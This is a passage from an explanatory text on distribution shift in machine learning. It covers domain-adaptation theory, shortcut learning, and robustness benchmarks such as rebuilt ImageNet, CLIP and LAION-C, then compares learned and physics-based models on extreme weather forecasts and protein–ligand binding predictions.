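Label shift is often the easiest to repair. Suppose a phrase occurs in 50% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail. In a mailbox where half the mail is spam, an email with this phrase has a 91% chance of being spam. In a mailbox where only 2% is spam, the chance is 17%, so a filter trained on the first mailbox would throw away a lot of good mail in the second. Anyone who knows the new share of spam can correct the filter with the same arithmetic. Concept shift requires new labels, because the old ones are wrong for the new user.

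Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answer for every input stays the same, because the learner was given answers only for the kinds of input that the old source produced.

### Why no learner is safe everywhere

Suppose a learner has to tell whether a photograph shows a cow. All its training photographs were taken by day, and all the new ones were taken at night. Two possible worlds have the same daylight photographs and labels, but opposite correct answers for every night photograph. The learner receives the same training data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers at night. Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%. In at least one world, the learner therefore does no better than a coin toss.

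A larger network or a million more daylight photographs would not change this. Unlabeled night photographs would not change it either, because they are the same in both worlds.

One of these worlds is absurd, since cows do not turn into something else after dark, but we know that from experience with cows and darkness, not from the training data. The argument applies to people as well as to deep learning. A physicist, for example, cannot extend the law of free fall to an unmeasured height without assuming that nature works the same way there. Success on new data therefore always rests partly on an assumption, which may come from a written law, from a network's inductive bias or from whoever chose the data.

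Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the shift is only a covariate shift. They proved that covariate shift combined with just one of the others guarantees nothing, unless the learner gets labelled examples from the new source. The two worlds above illustrate the case where covariate shift is combined with a classifier that does well on both. In each world, a single rule labels both day and night, and a learner with enough classifiers to choose from could use that rule, but the inputs are too different for the learner to find out which rule it is.

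A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that a learner can't distinguish using the data it has, even though this remedy helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also showed that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new source, which are often easy to collect.

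### A bound with three terms

A guarantee is possible if its conditions include how the old and new data are related. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and covers classifiers that answer yes or no. It calls the old distribution the source and the new one the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ*

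The source error is the classifier's error rate on fresh examples from the old source, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for this kind of learner. Any two classifiers that the learner could have chosen will disagree at some rate on source data and at some rate on target data. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs.

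The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single available classifier can achieve. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that λ* is zero if one of these classifiers labels both the source and target data perfectly.

The proof is short. Let h be the trained classifier and h* the one with the smallest sum.

1. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
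2. They disagree on target data at most ½ divergence more often than on source data.
3. On source data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two source errors added together.
4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½ divergence, and the source and target errors of h*, whose sum is λ*.

The published theorem adds a further term for estimating the divergence from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

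An engineer can estimate the divergence without any labels from the new source by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the divergence. But nobody can estimate λ* without target labels, so an engineer who lacks them has to assume its size. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate share this weakness, because they contain a term that can't be estimated.

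The bound therefore helps only if the old and new inputs are similar and some available rule works on both. Large networks make the similarity condition very hard to meet. They are flexible enough to fit random labels, so among the networks the learner could have chosen, there will often be two that agree on practically every old photograph and disagree on practically every new one. Half the divergence is then close to 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

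### The cow on the beach

A small example shows what the bound can miss. A learner has to recognise cows and can choose between two rules. One answers "cow" when the background is grass, and the other goes by the animal's shape. In the training photos of cows, the background rule is right 95% of the time and the shape rule 90%. Suppose the two rules do equally well on photos without cows, so that only the photos of cows affect which rule does better.

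The background rule scores higher than the shape rule on an ordinary test set, by 95% to 90%. On beaches, the background rule is right for only 5% of the cows, while the shape rule is still right for 90%.

If the two cues fail independently, the rules disagree on 14% of the training photos and 86% of the beach photos. Half the divergence is therefore 86 − 14 = 72 points. The shape rule has the smallest sum of errors, 10% + 10%, so λ* is 20 points.

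| Rule | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, beaches | Error, beaches | Bound on that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5 + 72 + 20 = 97% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10 + 72 + 20 = 102% |

The bound is correct for both rules, but it is nearly exact for the bad one and useless for the good one, and it ranks the bad rule above the good one. The bound will rank rules in the wrong order whenever their test-set errors do, because the divergence and λ* are the same for every rule and only the source error differs.

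A larger test set from the same source would only make the wrong choice look more certain. Ten labelled beach photos would be far more useful, since the shape rule would get about nine right and the background rule usually no more than one. Changing the training data also helps. If beach photos replace some of the pasture photos, the two rules tie when one photo in eighteen comes from a beach. Above that proportion, the shape rule wins on the ordinary test too.

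The example simplifies something that happens in practice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows in unusual places, such as a beach. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails on data that differ systematically. In another case, a network seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

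Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats hardly see.

Using the grass as a clue is reasonable. Grass is good evidence of a cow in a pasture, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. But to know that the shape rule is safer, somebody must know what would happen if a cow walked onto a beach. That is a question about intervention, the second of Pearl's levels, and counting pasture photos can't answer it.

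### Making old and new data look alike

The bound suggested training networks to turn photographs into internal features that have the same distribution for old and new data, a remedy that became popular. If a network achieves this, the divergence between the features is zero. Engineers can train for it without labels for the new data, while also training for low error on the old data.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed with a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this can fail completely. The old inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above. A single rule, "answer 1 between −½ and 1½", labels all of them correctly.

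The engineer now adds 1 to every old number and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half of the old data and the lower half of the new data, so a rule that makes no mistakes on the old data is wrong about every new input. The matching reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ* from 0 to 1. The engineer wouldn't notice, because λ* can't be measured without labels for the new data.

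Matching also causes errors when the share of each label changes. Suppose half the old photos show cows but only a tenth of the new ones do. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, any rule based on them will label the same share of photos "cow" in each. Its error rates on the old and new photos must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind.

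Many other methods try to make networks cope with new sources. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared a number of them using DomainBed, a common set of tests on images from different sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Once all the methods were equally well tuned, the purpose-built ones barely beat plain training on the pooled data. As with the optimisers, some of the earlier gains had probably come from weak baselines. The comparison also exposed a problem with tuning, which is that researchers have to choose the hyperparameters without data from the new source, because the methods are meant for sources whose data aren't available in advance.

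### Equal on the test, different in use

In the cow example, the training data favour the wrong rule, so retraining the same network would produce the same mistake. A different problem arises if the grass rule is also right only 90% of the time. The two rules then get the same score on the ordinary test, and something other than the score determines which one the network learns.

Geirhos and colleagues built such a case by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or position was enough to tell them apart. The network learned to use position, and did no better than guessing when position no longer distinguished the two. A convolutional network, which shares its weights across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Since the data were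 the same for both designs, the difference lay in their inductive bias.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how common such ties are. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks always scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary ImageNet score hardly helped predict which networks would do better on the pixelated photos.

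Networks trained on much more data had the same problem. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, scored 86.2% on ImageNet, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across copies. On images with very low contrast, the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points. The larger model did far better than the smaller one on average, but an engineer who trained one copy still couldn't tell from the ordinary test whether it was a good one.

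A test on retinal photographs comes closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The versions differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

Explicit knowledge does not automatically prevent this. Another of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The equations are known, and the simulated data follow them exactly. But in the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. One can estimate this difference from the early data, but not β or D separately.

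A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 days as well as one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. The early curves are the same, but the equations predict that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Gradient descent returned different answers depending on where it started. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside knowledge, for instance by observing how long patients stay infectious. The correct law narrowed the possibilities, but choosing among them required a further fact that fitting the early curve could not supply.

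### ImageNet rebuilt

These arguments show what can go wrong, but not how much usually goes wrong. One of the best-known measurements came from the group of Benjamin Recht, who had written the alchemy speech with Rahimi. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, many of which had come from there, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing site to check the labels.

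Every model did worse on them, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

The natural suspicion was that researchers had used the old test set so often that they had fitted their models to it. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

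new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A gain of one point on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test, which suggests that a decade of progress on ImageNet was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder and that the models could not handle the difference.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that much of that difference was an accident of how the new photos had been matched to the old. Recht's group had about ten workers judge whether each photo showed the object in its label, then chose new photos with the same rate of agreement as the old ones. With so few workers, an unclear photo can get a high rate by luck. This happened more often with the new photos, because the Flickr pool they came from still had many unclear photos, while ImageNet's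 makers had already removed most of theirs.

When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photo, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost by a typical model remained unexplained. The models therefore generalise to a faithful copy of ImageNet better than the first result suggested, but they are still sensitive to small changes. People can do as well on the new photos as on the old, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

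### Accuracy along a line

The straight line also appeared outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. On the rebuilt ImageNet, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 after a standard rescaling. The R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region. Changing a model's size, training time or number of examples from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

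This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy was hardly any help. Their 50 networks all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, while Miller's models ranged from poor to excellent. Ordinary accuracy can distinguish a weak model from a strong one even if it can't distinguish between two strong ones.

The line also fails for some shifts. One of Miller's collections contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Models that found tumours with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced this spread but didn't remove it.

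The relation can even reverse, as in the cow example, where the rule with the better ordinary score is much worse on beaches. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this reversal. They also proved conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on new data. An engineer can't tell from ordinary test data which of these situations applies.

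### Why CLIP did better

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Most models trained on ImageNet dropped about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP dropped 6. On Recht's line, a model that scores 75% on the old test should score about 63% on the new one, but a model with CLIP's smaller drop would score 69%. Researchers call the extra 6 points effective robustness. Fang and colleagues write that several years of intensive research had produced no algorithm that gave such gains on these tests.

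CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so there were several possible explanations. It was trained on more data and more varied data, it used a different loss, and it learned from sentences instead of labels. The sentences were the most interesting explanation, since they might have given the network something closer to knowledge of what a cow is.

Fang and colleagues tested the candidate causes one at a time. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos and trained some models on the photos with this text and others on the same photos with ordinary labels. The models that learned from text were no more robust than the others. In another experiment, they took a large set of captioned web photos and replaced each caption with a class label, which they found by searching the caption for class names. A model trained with no other language processing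 roughly matched CLIP-style training on the same photos. The quantity of data was not the cause either, because earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

The remaining explanation was the variety of the photos. Language helped only indirectly, because people who train on captions don't have to label every image and can use a much wider range of them. The cow example would predict this, since a model trained on enough photos of cows on beaches would learn to recognize cows by their shape. However, most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

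### Tests for models that have seen the web

The success of web data has made it harder to test models on images unlike their training data. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019, adds noise, blur, snow and similar damage to ImageNet photos. Such damage was new to a network trained on the clean originals. But the web is full of blurred and snowy pictures, so the training data of a model trained on it already includes similar images.

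Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that scores on the old test had levelled off, and designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photo as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. This is a covariate shift, as defined above, because a dog covered with stickers should still be labelled a dog. The researchers tested 58 models on 16 broad categories, such as dogs and boats. The table gives the results for one large model trained on web images and ImageNet, before and after further training on the distortions.

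| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Brightness changed in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted photos still contain enough information to recognise most of the objects, but the model had not learned to use it. Even so, its 88% accuracy on a pattern that was probably not in its training data is far above the 6% or so expected from guessing. So some of what a web-trained model learns carries over to new conditions.

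People find these pictures hard too. Nineteen students looked at each picture for up to 2.5 seconds and chose a category. The best models roughly matched the best student on the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did much better than that student on the other three distortions. On the most extreme vertical lines, people beat every model. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of the best models on distorted images.

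That is a real change, but the comparison depends on which distortions were used. Li and colleagues chose them partly because they were difficult for models, and set the hardest level so that either people or a particular model could only guess. The models and the students also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues say the models very likely used background pixels, among other cues. The photos came from ImageNet, where a boat is usually on water, so a model can do well on this test by relying on the background, the same shortcut that fails for a cow on a beach.

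Newer tests are therefore designed to break such associations. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text, describes tests that swap the colours of two objects, move an object to the other side of a scene or change a number in a chart. Models often give the same answer as before, even though the correct answer has changed. The survey also says that few tests vary the wording of the question, so it is hard to know whether a model would still answer correctly if the question were simply reworded.

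### How far wider data goes

Training data is now broad enough that blur and snow are mostly no longer out of distribution, but models still lose accuracy on images that remain unusual. *OODBench* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested did significantly worse on its harder set of unusual images than on ordinary ones. Other models sorted the images, which may be part of why the set is hard. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that even industry-scale models have only limited robustness to everyday changes in an image. Additional training to give altered and original images similar internal features improved robustness without making the models less useful otherwise.

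Hospital scans are a better test of the boundary, because they are rare on the web and hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. *nnFoundation* (2026) tests models for three-dimensional scans on seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, using the Dice score, which is 1 when the region the model marks matches the correct one exactly. A convolutional network with broad initial training scored 0.849 on familiar data and 0.749 on unfamiliar data. The same network without that training scored 0.824 and 0.704. Broad training raised the score more on unfamiliar scans (by 0.045) than on familiar ones (by 0.025), but the better model still scored 0.100 lower on unfamiliar scans, a drop four times as large as its gain from broad training on familiar ones.

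More data of roughly the right kind is not always enough. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) compared models on breast X-rays from several sources. Models trained on mammograms together with text did best on average, but their advantage depended on the task and dataset. Neither initial training on general radiology nor adapting a model to mammograms from a single source consistently helped. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, remained competitive. The study kept each model's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so full retraining might change the ranking.

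Broader training data has also made it harder to tell what lies outside it. When a model was trained only on ImageNet, a researcher could blur a photo and be fairly sure that the result was new to the model. Nobody knows everything in a training set of billions of web images, and Nguyen points out that no method is generally reliable for telling whether an input is out of distribution. A hospital therefore can't work out such a model's limits from the training data, but it can test the model on a few hundred of its own labelled scans and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner.

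## Weather and molecules: prediction with and without physical laws

Researchers can compare neural networks with programs based on physical laws in weather forecasting, but not in image recognition, where nobody has equations for what makes a photograph a picture of a cow. Computers have forecast the weather from the laws of physics since 1950, and in the past few years networks trained on past weather have begun to compete with those forecasts. Biochemists can make a similar comparison for how small molecules attach to proteins.

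### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses the laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the behaviour of gases to calculate how fast each value is changing, then updates all the values to a few minutes later and repeats. If the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air gets 5 °C colder with every 100 km to the west, the wind carries the air 6 km in ten minutes and the temperature at a fixed point falls by 0.3 °C. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas adjusted to fit observations.

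A learned model replaces most of this with a single network:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and θ is the network's weights. In FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, x consists of 20 quantities at every point of a global grid. Training adjusts θ until M turns each past state into the one that followed six hours later. The network has no built-in rule that wind carries cold air. To forecast five days ahead, the computer runs M 20 times, using each output as the next input.

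Most learned weather models still rely on physics indirectly, because they train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physical model. Most also need a physics-based system to estimate the current weather before they can start a forecast.

On 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) put its learned model, AIFS, into daily use alongside its physical model, and reported that AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS's medium-range errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports gains of up to 25% for an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts instead of one, but worse forecasts high in the atmosphere.

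So a system without explicit laws can forecast ordinary weather better than one that has them. But these scores are averages, and the weather on most days resembles weather in the training data.

### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet can predict tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so they removed every example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics from the training data for 1979 to 2015. This cut the data by a quarter and excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For comparison, they also used the full dataset and one that was a quarter smaller but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the network on each dataset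 and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The networks whose training data included strong storms forecast such storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The networks without such data forecast some strengthening for about a day, until the real storm's pressure reached 988 hPa. After that, their forecast storms almost stopped strengthening, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks forecast that it would weaken. They were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores.

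Networks could, however, learn about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. Sun and colleagues made two more datasets, one without strong tropical storms in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Networks trained on these did much better on Category 5 storms in the region whose strong storms had been removed than networks trained without any strong tropical storms. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics, which remained in every dataset, didn't help. Their pressures are just as low, but they get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat of condensing water. Examples with similar pressures were evidently not enough for the network without a similar mechanism.

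The researchers also checked a physical law. A little above the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and f depends on latitude. The left side is the inward pull of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of going round in a circle on a rotating planet. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this rule. But the networks trained on all storms broke it about as badly as those trained without the strong ones, and still forecast the storms far better. Sun and colleagues therefore blame the missing examples for the failure, and doubt that building in this one law would fix it.

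The experiment used only FourCastNet, partly because it takes relatively little compute to train. Even so, each copy took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so all 25 took roughly 700 processor-days. Newer models might extrapolate better, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them at this scale.

A storm in Dubai in April 2024 provides a partial check. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two newer learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. The training data included storms of the same type with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think the models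 learned from those. They call this translocation, and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm well.

### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported a much larger comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. This gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm. Most of the learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, on all weather taken together, but HRES beat all of them on the records at almost every lead time. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records,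 and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if there were a soft cap near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

By October, Zhang had co-written a paper that made the result look less decisive. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models in 2022. Their rates work out as follows for every 100 heat records that occurred:

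| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record fell leaves out the last column. A forecaster scored this way does well by predicting records too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that counts false alarms, HRES did worse than all three learned models at longer ranges. That score is open to question too, since it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, and officials preparing a city for a heatwave may want misses penalized more. Biegert and colleagues also found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

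Zhang's group anticipated this objection in April. In one check, they kept only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. But the comparison has a second problem. Suppose tomorrow will be either 36 °C or 42 °C, with equal probability, and the record is 40 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting 39 °C, so it doesn't forecast a record even if it has learned the probabilities exactly. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach 42 °C.

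Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, therefore compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, that also produce dozens of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39 and 45% of heat records on land were hotter than all 50 of the physical ensemble's forecasts. Only 9 to 17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts, and 11 to 21% were hotter than all of WeatherGen's. For forecasts three days ahead, a standard measure of error in the predicted probability of a record was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the physical ensemble.

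This is a strong answer to the claim that learned models can't forecast record heat, but the study covers only one year and one variable. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead of ECMWF's operational analysis, the physical ensemble did better on records at some times of day. The learned models still did better when checked against weather station measurements, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50 to 52% of records, meaning that the record was above every forecast, while the physical ensemble missed 62 to 63%. A statistical correction fitted to the physical ensemble's past errors cut its misses to 9 to 16%, so many of them came from a bias that a few fitted numbers could remove. The corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities than the learned models.

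The new result is also compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in Seville, so a network may have trained on many examples of similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a weakness on events beyond the training data. To test for one, researchers would have to remove comparable heatwaves everywhere from the training data and retrain the models.

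Even when strong storms are in the training data, AI can forecast a cyclone's location well but its intensity poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physical ensemble did, but underestimated their strongest winds. ERA5 also underestimates such winds, so the network may have learned the error from it. Better data fixed this weakness, which one might have attributed to missing physics. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a version also trained on a database of real cyclones, which forecasts intensity better than a specialised physical model with a far finer grid.

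### Binding sites that no longer bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called the binding site. Networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position about 81% of the time. Given the pocket's location, it does so 93% of the time, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program.

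Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested what models predict when the pocket where a protein binds another molecule stops working. They used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven of the amino acids, the protein's building blocks, that touch the ATP. They did this in three different ways and gave the altered proteins to four predictors. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay in place.

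| Replacement | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four predictors did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all placed ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side group | 42% | all kept it there |
| Phenylalanine, which fills the pocket | 0% | two kept it there; the others moved it, but not far |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0% | all kept it there |

Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The same thing happened with a second protein that was in none of the training sets, except that one predictor had got it wrong from the start. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 proteins and ran them through AlphaFold 3. More than half of the molecules it had placed correctly before the changes stayed where they were.

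The glycine row is weaker evidence than the other two. In the researchers' own simulation, ATP would still be bound much of the time, so keeping it in the pocket is a reasonable prediction. Their tests on the small molecule are also mixed. When they attached methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, a predictor called Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first, which the researchers praise as the expected response. In the simulation, however, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and left only with the second. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually and may have been more accurate.

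But the two rows at 0% are hard to explain away. Masters and colleagues plausibly attribute them to the search for related proteins and known structures that most of these predictors rely on. Changing eleven amino acids out of about 300 hardly affects the search, so much of the input stays the same. The training data probably contributes too, because its structures show molecules that did bind, which gives the networks few examples of a pocket that doesn't bind a molecule.

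Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond deliberately altered proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that the accuracy of current predictors depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data, whatever the measure of success. Chemists designing a new drug often care most about molecules unlike the known ones. They can still use a predictor to suggest a molecule's position and a physical simulation to check it, which is roughly what Masters and colleagues recommend.

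### Equations with a network inside

A weather model can combine physical laws with learning. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes one such hybrid, NeuralGCM. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of air from the equations, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid, which physical models estimate with approximate formulas. Because the solver is differentiable, gradient descent can train the network on errors in the finished forecast.

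The equations keep NeuralGCM stable over long periods. Given sea temperatures, it can simulate decades of climate, while a purely learned weather model has no physical law to stop small errors from building up. NeuralGCM also needs far less computing than a conventional climate model.

Using physical equations limits the model's detail. The solver must take many short steps, and the available version has a grid of 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km at the equator, against 0.25 degrees for the leading learned models. It doesn't forecast the temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues had to leave it out of their main comparison and test it at higher altitudes. The equations also don't ensure that the learned part works in new conditions. Kochkov and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't extrapolate to a substantially different climate, and Sun and colleagues warned in 2025 against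 assuming, without testing, that hybrids forecast unprecedented storms better.

### Does a good forecast give understanding?

The philosopher Claus Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) that a meteorologist who reads a network's storm forecast usually doesn't understand why the storm is coming. To understand why something happens, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it for good reasons, and be able to reason with it, for instance to work out what would happen if the sea were cooler. A network might contain such an explanation, as the one that learned addition on a circle did. But scientists normally don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or use it.

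Beisbart allows that scientists can also learn from a network by investigating it. For example, the cyclone model trained on real storms forecasts intensity well from coarse data, which suggests that the large-scale state of the atmosphere contains more information about a storm's strength than meteorologists had thought. This is a discovery about storms, but people had to infer it from the model's success.

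Some philosophers go further and say that machine learning uses no theory at all. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that this is impossible, since a learner needs assumptions to go beyond its data. People introduce these assumptions when they choose the problem, collect the data, design and train the network, and decide how to test it. Andrews adds that researchers who believe they have no theory do worse science, because they mistake their arbitrary choices for discoveries.

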